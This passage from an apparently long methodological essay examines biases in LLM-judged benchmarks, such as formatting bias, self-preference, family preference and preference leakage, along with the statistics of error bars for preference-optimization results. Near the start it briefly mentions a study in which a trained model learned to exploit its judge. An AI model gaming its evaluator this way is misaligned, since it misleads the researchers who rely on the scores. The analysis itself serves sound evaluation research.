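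AlpacaEval 2 corrects only for length, so a method can still gain from headings and bold text. Style control removes more of the effect of style, but it covers only the features in the regression and cannot correct a judge that misses a factual error. In the study from Meta and Yale, it also did not reveal that the model had learned to exploit its judge.

### When formatting is part of quality

Readers may have good reasons to value clear formatting, and if so, style control removes part of what makes an answer useful. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants in which headings, emphasis and similar signals improved learning on average. They also analyzed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a site run by the French government that works like Chatbot Arena. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19%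 higher odds of winning, after adjustment for other formatting and for which models wrote the answers. Adjusting for length and language as well reduced this to 11%.

Voters seemed to reward formatting mainly where it was useful. More bold text was associated with 39% higher odds of winning on requests for advice and 35% higher odds on summaries, but had no clear association with winning on translations. Code blocks were associated with higher odds on programming tasks and lower odds on writing tasks. These figures are approximate because the researchers sorted the prompts with simple keyword rules.

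Correcting the Compar:IA ranking for formatting did not bring it closer to tests of ability, as would be expected if formatting were only a source of bias. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This fell to 0.703 with the formatting correction and 0.635 with further corrections for length and language. The formatting correction lowered the correlation with all seven measures that Zilinskas and colleagues tested, but each drop could be due to chance.

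The index comparison leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that style control affects most. In July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st on the live leaderboard and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Capability tests also give little credit for clarity, so correcting for style could make a ranking agree better with them while removing credit for something readers value. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings together.

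Counting style as quality is most justified when both answers are correct and the goal is to predict which one people would rather read. It is less justified when a model is the judge, because readers' tastes support rewarding style only as much as readers would, and GPT-4.1 appears to reward bold text more than they do.

The argument fails when good presentation makes an error easier to believe. On Compar:IA, bold text was associated with 44% higher odds of winning on legal questions and 36% higher odds on health questions, where many users cannot easily check the answer. We cannot tell from the votes how often the better-formatted answer was wrong.

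It also fails when a developer tailors a model's style to the voters and releases a different model. In April 2025, the operators of Chatbot Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model, said they would add the publicly released version, and changed their rules for developers.

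Developers can often change a model's formatting without training it, which poses a further difficulty for a new training method. For example, a DPO-trained model with one extra line in its prompt could also produce the headings that Meng and colleagues liked in a SimPO answer.

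## Do judges favour models related to them?

In the usual test of a preference optimization method, GPT-4 models label the training data, write the baseline answers and judge the results. Three kinds of favouritism could therefore affect the scores:

- Self-preference is extra support for answers that the judge wrote itself, beyond what their quality earns. On AlpacaEval 2, it would help the baseline and lower every tested model's win rate.
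- Family preference is the same extra support for answers from other models in the judge's family.
- Preference leakage is the inflation of a model's score because its training data came from the judge or a relative of the judge.

Most models in preference optimization papers are versions of Llama or Mistral, so a GPT judge would not favour them for belonging to its own family. They could still benefit from leakage, because their training data often came from GPT-4.

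### Self-preference

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compared each judge's verdicts with the combined verdict of three outside models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The outside models gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself. It would have looked biased if compared only with Llama, which gave Qwen's answers 50.0%.

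Small judges overrated themselves much more than large ones did. When Qwen2.5-Instruct models of different sizes judged their own answers against Llama's, the 0.5-billion-parameter model rated itself 41.7 points above the outside verdict, and the 14-billion-parameter model rated itself 2.1 points above it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had rated almost equally, and found that stronger models were often no less biased. The two results may be compatible, since Yang and colleagues excluded judges that could not reliably pick the better answer when the difference was large.

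*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the study of medical answers, found self-preference in frontier models. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen3.8-27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Showing the models' names reduced the average by only 0.09, so hiding them does little to prevent self-preference.

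Measuring favouritism by a judge's win rate for its own answers would have given a different result. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges usually put them first too. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of competing ones, but still placed them higher than the other judges did. The doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so there is no human ranking to compare with the judges' rankings.

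### Family preference

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated family preference from self-preference by never showing a judge its own answers. They used four families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and 194 prompts from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench. A judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families on every prompt in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

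A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Averaging these gives $P(j,c)$, the support that judge family $j$ gives to candidate family $c$. An obvious way to look for bias is to ask whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen more than it supports the other families. But Qwen may deserve that support. Awuni and colleagues make the problem explicit by splitting the support into parts:

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}.$$

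Here $b_c$ is the candidate family's general strength, on which all judges agree on average, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. The $b$ values sum to zero over the four families, and the $\gamma$ values sum to zero over each judge's candidates and over each candidate's judges. For a family $f$, the two possible comparisons then give

$$\underbrace{P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c)}_{\text{one judge, different candidates}} = \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff}), \qquad \underbrace{P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)}_{\text{one candidate, different judges}} = \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}.$$

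Comparing candidates under one judge leaves $b_f$ in the result, so a judge looks more biased than it is if its family is strong and less biased if its family is weak. Comparing judges on the same candidate removes $b_f$. The table gives the support in percent and the differences in points. The last column relies on the constraint that each judge's four averages sum to 200.

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other judges | Lift, comparing judges | Apparent bias, comparing candidates |
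|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges give their own families the same lift. The faulty measure makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair because Qwen's answers are the strongest of the four families' and Yi's are the weakest. The apparent bias correlates with the families' strength at 0.95. The average lift across families is 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

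The effect also held after accounting for human verdicts. Two researchers in language processing agreed on the winner, or on a tie, in 266 of 400 comparisons. Adding their verdicts to the regression on matching items changed the same-family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. The size of the lift is less certain than its direction, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points over 72 ways of analysing the data and dropping to 3.7 without the Qwen judge. Judges also reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed. Each reversal counts as a tie, which hides any family preference in that comparison.

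Judges may favour related models because those models' text is more predictable to them. To test this, the researchers measured the probability each judge assigned to the tokens in each answer. The typical token had a probability of about 50% when the answer came from the judge's family and 25% when it didn't. Controlling for this predictability in the regression cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which reduced the same-family advantage in odds from about 35% to 12%.

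This regression does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Adding other variables could change the coefficients, and a clearly written answer may be both easier to predict and better. Awuni and colleagues suggest testing the cause directly by changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed.

They also compared the 6.7-point lift with the gaps between neighbours in a May 2026 snapshot of AlpacaEval 2's top ten. The lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps, and the median gap was 1.09 points. This compares only their sizes, because the lift is a difference between judges and the leaderboard uses a single judge. Family preference could reverse the order of two neighbours only if one is more closely related to that judge than the other.

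None of these judges came from OpenAI. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, tested GPT judges along with Claude, Llama and Mistral ones. Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded all the answers on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. Three trained people graded each answer too, and a regression predicted the judge's grade from theirs:

$$\tilde{S} = \text{constants} + \beta_j S + \gamma_j \,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F \,[\text{relative's answer}].$$

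Here $\tilde{S}$ is the grade from judge $j$ and $S$ is the average human grade. The constants account for some judges being more lenient than others and some qualities receiving higher grades. Each bracket equals 1 if the description inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ measures self-preference and $\lambda_F$ measures family preference.

GPT and Claude judges gave related models higher grades than the human grades predicted. Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B marked down its own answers. GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's preference for their own answers is worth around 0.02 on a scale where most average grades lie between 0.90 and 1.00. That difference looks small but is enough to change the order of two strong models.

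The Llama results differ less than they first appear to. Llama had the smallest lift in the four-family study, and a slight preference may show up when a judge has to choose a winner but disappear when it can give both answers nearly full marks. A weakness of the regression is that family preference also appears when a judge rates some feature of style more highly than people do and related models happen to write that way. For GPT and Claude, though, the result held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human grades with grades from judges in other families.

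In the medical study, judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. The researchers do not treat this as a separate measure of family preference, because it includes each model's ranking of its own answer. A rough estimate from the published averages suggests that judges favour a relative's answer almost as much as their own. If each judge and answer has equal weight, 1.22 and 1.27 together imply that a judge ranks its own answer about 1.4 positions higher, and its relative's about 1.2 positions higher, than judges from other families do.

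### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, asked whether a judge also favours models from other families that learned from its data. They considered three relationships between the judge and the model that supplies the training data: they are the same model, one descends from the other through further training or training on its answers, or both belong to the same family.

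In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For each set of answers, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen2.5-14B, neither of which had any earlier chat training. The three models that wrote the answers then judged pairs of the trained copies on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

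On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o preferred the Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers to the one trained on Gemini's in 55.1% of cases. Gemini, judging the same answers, preferred the GPT-4o-trained model in only 36.8%, so the choice of judge decided which model won.

The preference leakage score expresses this gap as a single number. The two judges give the GPT-4o-trained model an average win rate of 45.95%. GPT-4o's own figure is 9.15 points higher, which is 19.9% of that average. For the Gemini-trained model, the average is 54.05%, and Gemini's figure of 63.2% exceeds it by 16.9% of the average. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When win rates are near 50%, the score is close to the judges' disagreement in percentage points, which is 18.3 here.

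| Data sources and judges | Trained model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral-7B | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen2.5-14B | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral-7B | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen2.5-14B | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Mistral-7B | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.0% | 2.3% |

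The last two rows show that leakage does not always occur. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 rated each other's students similarly, perhaps because the two judges favour similar answers. A judge from another company is therefore not always an independent check.

For the other relationships, Li and colleagues used only Mistral-7B and the pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini. To create descendants, they trained new copies of Mistral on answers written by the Mistral models they had already trained. For family relationships, they kept the original training data and used other GPT and Gemini models as judges.

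| Relationship between data source and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Data source descends from judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% |
| Data source descends from judge, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% |
| Same family, closely related (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Same family, more distant (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 3.3% | 2.2% |

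Leakage remained strong when the judge influenced the new model only through another model's answers. A developer could therefore have this problem without using the judge's data directly. The effect was less than half as large between closely related models as it was for the same model.

The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students. But a small text classifier identified the source of the training data 82.4% of the time, compared with about a third by guessing, so the students had picked up a recognizable style. In a further test with GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Removing only the formatting lowered it to 9.8%.

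All these figures come from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on the data source's text. In preference optimization, the source can instead only choose between answers the model wrote itself. To test this, Li and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B on human-written conversations. The model then wrote two answers to each prompt, GPT-4o or Gemini picked the better one, and the researchers trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The leakage score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.7% and 18.4% for supervised fine-tuning. The 2.7% comes from comparing models trained with different labellers, whereas papers on new methods usually compare models trained with the same one.

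### Does the bias cancel between methods?

Suppose a paper trains two copies of one model on the same pairs, one with DPO and one with a new method. Self-preference helps the baseline against both copies, and both are equally related to the judge. What remains is any difference in how closely they have come to resemble the labelling model:

$$\text{measured lead} \approx \text{real lead} + L\,(m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{DPO}}).$$

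In this simple picture, $L$ is the bonus for a model that has fully adopted the labeller's manner, and $m$ is the share of that manner each method has picked up. Suppose DPO has picked up 60% and the new method 80%. If $L$ is 3 points, the new method gains an undeserved 0.6 points over DPO. If $L$ is 18 points, it gains 3.6, which would account for most of SimPO's average lead over DPO.

The data determines which of these cases is more realistic. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and was also one of the 17 models that wrote its answers, so methods trained on the original pairs can copy some of GPT-4's text. SimPO's Instruct setups used neither GPT-4's answers nor its labels, so GPT-4's influence on them is less direct.

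There is some evidence that models favour their own answers less when the models being compared were trained on the same data. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations and had each judge its own answers against the other's. Self-preference was 2.1 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the chat versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained on different data. This supports the idea that much of the bias cancels, though the judges here were the trained models themselves.

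There is no reason to expect the bias to cancel when a new method uses its own training data. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* studied Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which repeats DPO over three rounds. In each round, the model writes several answers per prompt, an annotator scores them together with an answer from a stronger model, and DPO trains the model on pairs of answers with clearly different scores. In the main runs, GPT-4o was the annotator, the stronger model, the judge and one of two baselines. GPT-4o wrote the higher-scoring answer in 23% to 67% of the new pairs, depending on the round.

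The researchers then used Llama 3.1 70B instead of GPT-4o as the annotator and kept GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The DPO run used the original UltraFeedback answers and ratings.

| Training | Against GPT-4o | Against GPT-4 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 49.6 |
| DPO | 37.0 | 66.4 |
| DNO, Llama 3.1 70B as annotator | 40.1 | 58.9 |
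| DNO, GPT-4o as annotator | 45.3 | 70.2 |

DNO gained 13.6 points over the starting model against the GPT-4o baseline when GPT-4o was the annotator, and 8.4 when Llama was. Switching to Llama also cut DNO's lead over DPO from 8.3 points to 3.1, and turned its lead against the older GPT-4 into a 7.5-point deficit. Leakage would produce this pattern, but GPT-4o may also be a better annotator, and the researchers say they cannot separate the two explanations. They also did not record which model supplied the stronger answers in the Llama-annotated run. On a Mistral model, replacing GPT-4o with Mistral Large as the annotator reduced the gain only from 11.7 points to 9.5, and the two annotators gave nearly the same result against the older GPT-4.

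Another experiment removed GPT-4o's answers from the training data but kept its ratings. The length-controlled win rate fell by 6.9 points against GPT-4o and 14.1 against the older GPT-4, while the raw win rate changed by less than two points in both cases. The trained model's answers also became half as long. The drop may therefore reflect the length correction, which is unreliable for very long answers, more than GPT-4o's preference for its own style. Each result comes from a single training run.

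A cleaner test would compare the same two trained models under two judges, one related to the labeller and one unrelated. If the new method's lead shrinks under the unrelated judge, part of that lead probably came from leakage. Switching to another GPT model is not enough, because it is also related to the labeller. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, for example, used GPT-4.1 to judge the models released with the SimPO paper.

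Some papers use judges from outside the GPT family. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) trains variants of DPO that use UltraFeedback's ratings as well as its preferences, and has Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose between the resulting models. One variant, RDPO, had a high win rate against the other methods on all three starting models. This lead does not depend on a GPT judge, but it could still reflect some leakage, because Claude and GPT-4o may favour similar responses. In additional experiments by Li and colleagues, the pair of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had leakage scores of 8.6% and 10.4% on AlpacaEval 2, about half those of GPT-4o and Gemini.

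*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses judges from two companies, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. This is closer to the cleaner test because readers can check whether a lead under one judge also appears under the other. On Llama-3-8B, however, the paper's own method, MMPO, has no lead to check, since its best win rate against the SFT model is 63.4% and DPO's is 64.5%.

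If leakage produced much of SimPO's lead over DPO, the lead should be larger in the Base setups, which used the original UltraFeedback pairs. In SimPO's original results, the lead averaged 5.1 points in the Base setups and 4.9 in the Instruct setups. These figures give no evidence that SimPO's advantage came from copying GPT-4, although the setups also used different starting models, which could have offset the effect of leakage.

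## How large must a difference be to exceed noise?

Even if a judge had no bias at all, two equally good models would rarely get the same win rate. Chance affects an AlpacaEval 2 score in four ways:

- The test contains 805 particular prompts, and another 805 of the same kind might suit a model better or worse.
- A model that samples its answers would write something different on a second attempt.
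- The judge may change its verdict when it sees the same two answers again.
- Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a run with a different random seed produces a slightly different model.

### What an error bar covers

Let a model's score on prompt $i$ be $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the average score it would get on that prompt over many attempts and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of this attempt. For $n$ independent prompts, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

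$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}.$$

The first part comes from the choice of prompts, and the second comes from the sampling of answers and the judge's inconsistency. In the second part, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of $\epsilon_i$.

AlpacaEval calculates its standard error from the spread of scores over the prompts, which reflects both parts. This standard error leaves out variation between training runs, because all the scores come from one trained model. Some papers report the standard deviation over several training seeds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that this figure ignores luck in the choice of prompts, because every run is tested on the same ones.

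| Source of chance | Standard error over prompts | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Yes | No |
| Sampling of answers | Yes | Yes |
| Judge's inconsistency | Yes | Yes |
| Training run | No | Yes |

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answers even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that this setting reduced the rate of flipped verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Rerunning AlpacaEval on the same answers can hide this inconsistency because the program stores and reuses each verdict, according to its documentation.

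Random changes in verdicts largely cancel out over many prompts. If 8% of 805 yes-or-no verdicts changed at random, 64 would change, but the typical net change would be 8 verdicts, or 1 percentage point. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four Gemini and Claude judges at temperature zero. Between a fifth and three-quarters of the pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because there were too few prompts. The inconsistency of a single judging run made at most one more pair indistinguishable.

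Changing the judge had a larger effect than repeating the main judge's verdicts. Of 15 expected orderings between two models, 12 held every time the main judge repeated its verdicts, but only 8 held under every judge. Neither column of the table covers the variation between judges.

### The standard error of a win rate

Suppose each verdict is either a win, worth 1, or a loss, worth 0, and the probability of a win is $p$. The variance of one verdict is then $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent verdicts divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

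$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a win rate of 25% on 805 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 805} = 0.015$, or 1.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 22% to 28%. At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.8 points.

AlpacaEval 2's standard errors are often somewhat smaller than the yes-or-no formula gives, because its verdicts are probabilities and a close call moves the average less than a full win or loss. *AlphaPO* (2025), which introduces a variant of SimPO, reports a standard error of 1.40 for a DPO model with a raw win rate of 36.8%, where the formula gives 1.70.

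Published errors for length-controlled win rates are smaller still. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of about 0.8 for models trained from Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for the raw win rates. For Mistral 7B, the length-controlled errors are only about 0.06 to 0.15, which is hard to believe for a test with 805 prompts. Length-controlled errors may leave out part of the uncertainty, so 0.8 could also be too low.

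The formula also assumes that the scores are independent. In MT-Bench the judge grades two replies in each conversation, and in Arena-Hard it judges every prompt twice, so neither test has as many independent results as judgments. Miller recommends treating related scores as a group when calculating the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this tripled the standard error. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual formulas are inadequate for tests with fewer than a few hundred.

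### Two models on the same prompts

To compare two models, we need the standard error of the difference between their scores. If their errors are independent, it is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}.$$

If each model's score has a standard error of 0.8 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.13 points, so a lead must exceed about 2.2 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

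A method that is truly 2.2 points better would pass this test only about half the time, because chance lowers the measured lead as often as it raises it. To have an 80% chance of passing, the true lead must be 0.84 standard errors larger, which gives (1.96 + 0.84) × 1.13 = 3.2 points.

Independence is usually too pessimistic an assumption here. Both models answer the same prompts, and a prompt on which one does badly against the baseline is often hard for the other too. Subtracting the scores prompt by prompt removes this shared difficulty. With $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$, the paired standard error is

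$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{n}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. The table shows what this means for two models with standard errors of 0.8.

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval | True gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
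| 0 | 1.13 | ±2.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | ±1.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | ±1.0 | 1.4 |

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error is usually about as large as the error of a single model, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. Wang's tests all have right answers, so this rule may not carry over to tests scored by a judge.

Researchers who have the verdicts can do this calculation, but readers who have only a table of win rates and standard errors can't, because the table doesn't include the correlation. Length-controlled scores are not simple averages, so for these the researchers can repeatedly draw 805 prompts at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and refit both regressions each time.

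Averaging several answers to each prompt can also help, especially when the two models are closely related. Wang gives an example with two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 programming tasks. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five successive checkpoints of each run raised it to 3.5. Adding prompts helps too, but slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many.

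AlpacaEval's documentation suggests that a small sample can be enough, since 150 prompts separated 74 of 78 pairs of models on the first version of the test. But those models had win rates as far apart as 15% and 95%, whereas preference optimization papers compare closely related models.

### How published leads compare

The next table lists some length-controlled leads on AlpacaEval 2.

| Comparison | Lead in points |
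|---|---|
| SimPO over DPO, four main setups | 3.8 to 6.4 |
| AlphaPO over SimPO, three setups | 1.4 to 3.3 |
| LSC-DPO over its closest competitor, Llama-3-8B | 3.1 |
| DPOP over SimPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.3 |
| RMiPO over its closest competitor, four setups | −0.8 to 0.6 |

With a standard error of 0.8 per model and no pairing, SimPO's four leads are all too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. Most of the later leads are close to the 2.2-point threshold or below it. If the correlation between paired scores were 0.8, only RMiPO's lead would still be inconclusive.

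These comparisons depend heavily on the 0.8. AlphaPO's raw win rates exceeded SimPO's by 3.0, 4.1 and 1.1 points, with standard errors of about 1.4 on each rate. Without pairing, the difference between two such scores has an interval of about ±4 points, so only the 4.1-point lead is significant, and barely. On Arena-Hard, AlphaPO led SimPO by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each score had a 95% interval of about ±2 points.

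### The best of many attempts

Suppose researchers test 20 equally good methods. Through luck alone, the highest score will on average be 1.9 standard errors above the mean of all 20, or 1.5 points if the standard error is 0.8 points. Testing all the methods on the same prompts reduces this gap, because some of the luck then raises or lowers every score together. If the errors in any two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected gap shrinks to 1.1 points.

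The same thing happens when researchers try several settings and report the one with the best test score. If the settings are equally good, the best of four will score about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.5 and the best of 16 1.8. A method tuned over more settings than its rival can therefore lead by luck alone. Ten values were tried for LD-DPO and only one is listed for DPO, so luck could account for 1.2 points of LD-DPO's average lead of 3.6, if the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

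Researchers still have to search for good settings, because the choice can make a large real difference. In *LSC-DPO*, raising beta from 0.01 to 0.80 lowered DPO's length-controlled win rate from 19.2 to 6.6. Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing settings on other prompts and then running the real test once.

Selection between papers is harder to correct. If researchers mostly write up the variants that beat DPO, published leads over DPO will be too large on average, even when every paper reports its own results correctly.

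### The AdaDPO results

*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to see how chance and selection affect a typical claim. The method is based on the observation that DPO changes the probability of the rejected answer more readily than that of the chosen one. To compensate, AdaDPO multiplies beta for the chosen answer by a factor, capped at 2, that grows as training raises that answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

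The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with four learning rates and four values of beta, for 16 settings per method. They tested every model on all three benchmarks and reported the best score for each method.

| Benchmark | DPO | AdaDPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 46.4 | 48.3 | +1.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 44.5 | 46.1 | +1.6 |
| Arena-Hard (95% interval) | 42.9 (41.1–44.6) | 41.5 (39.7–43.1) | −1.4 |
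| MT-Bench | 8.01 | 8.03 | +0.02 |

The paper reports a standard error of 1.8 points for both methods on AlpacaEval 2, which matches the formula for yes-or-no outcomes applied to the raw win rates. Without pairing, the raw lead of 1.6 points has an interval of about ±5 points. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between the two methods' results, the interval would be ±3.5. The length-controlled lead of 1.9 points would also not be significant if each model had a standard error of 0.8.

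Chen and colleagues describe the Arena-Hard difference as not statistically significant, because the intervals overlap. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, but the unpaired interval on this difference is about ±2.4 points, so the conclusion holds unless the two models' scores are strongly correlated. They don't interpret the 0.02-point difference on MT-Bench because they consider it too small for a test with 80 questions.

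Selecting the best of 16 settings probably raised both methods' scores by similar amounts, so it does not obviously favour AdaDPO. But AdaDPO also has the cap, which DPO lacks. In a separate comparison of seven caps, using one beta and the better of two learning rates, a cap of 2 scored highest, at 44.2, while a cap of 2.5 scored 40.5. The paper calls performance robust for caps between 1.5 and 2.5, but this 3.7-point drop is almost twice AdaDPO's lead over DPO.

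The best evidence for AdaDPO is the full set of 16 comparisons, because it does not depend on picking the highest score. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of them. If the comparisons were independent coin tosses, 13 or more wins would occur only about 1% of the time, but they are not independent, because they share the prompts, the training data and the starting model, and neighbouring settings produce similar models. AdaDPO won only nine of the 16 on raw win rate. Its answers were shorter than DPO's in 12 of the 16, so the results fit a modest reduction in length better than a general improvement in quality.

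### Several training seeds

Each of the 32 models in that study comes from a single training run. There seems to be no published count of how many preference optimization papers repeat their runs. There is one for machine learning on graphs, where *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that the share of papers reporting standard deviations rose from 36% in 2017 to about 80% since 2022.

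Cost is the usual obstacle to repeating experiments with language models. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more briefly, gives no error bars because such experiments are "too expensive to run for many times". *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports one training run for each main model, but repeats supervised fine-tuning with three seeds on one data set. The averages there were close to the single-run results.

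A single training run can mislead, since the standard deviation between seeds reached 2.4 points on GSM8K in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026). Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point on AlpacaEval 2 and each model's standard error over prompts is 0.8. Seed variation then raises the true gap needed for an 80% chance of detection from 3.2 to 5.1 points. Testing both models on the same prompts doesn't remove this variation, but using four seeds per method would lower the required gap to about 3.7 points.

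*Less Data, Better Alignment* uses four seeds for every trained method. It introduces DMAPO, which has three graders score a model's own answers and trains only on those that all three rate clearly good or clearly bad. With text-davinci-003 as the baseline, DMAPO won 98.0% of comparisons and ORPO, the closest competitor, won 96.3%. The standard deviation over seeds was 0.3 points for both, so the 1.7-point lead is about eight standard errors, counting only variation between seeds.

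The same lead is much less certain once the chance involved in selecting prompts is taken into account. The lead is 14 of 805 prompts, which is only about two standard errors by the yes-or-no formula without pairing. Running several seeds therefore cannot replace computing an error bar over prompts.

The paper also compares DMAPO's answers directly with SimPO's on 129 new prompts. GPT-4o preferred DMAPO's answer on 50.4% of them and SimPO's on 27.1%, a lead of 23.3 points. The paper gives no margin of error, but these percentages imply about ±15 points, so the lead is well beyond what chance would explain for those prompts and that judge.

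Neither kind of error bar accounts for variation between starting models. DMAPO raised the MT-Bench score of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 7.41 to 7.50 but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 7.85 to 7.80.

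## Do the gains survive when every method is tuned equally?

A new method can also beat DPO because its hyperparameters were tuned better. Error bars don't show this, but a comparison that gives every method the same data, starting model and hyperparameter search can. Gorbatovski and colleagues came close to doing this with eight methods, and found that most of the differences were small after tuning. The main exception was that losses that compare the two answers in a pair usually did better than losses that score each answer separately.

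### Eight methods in one pipeline

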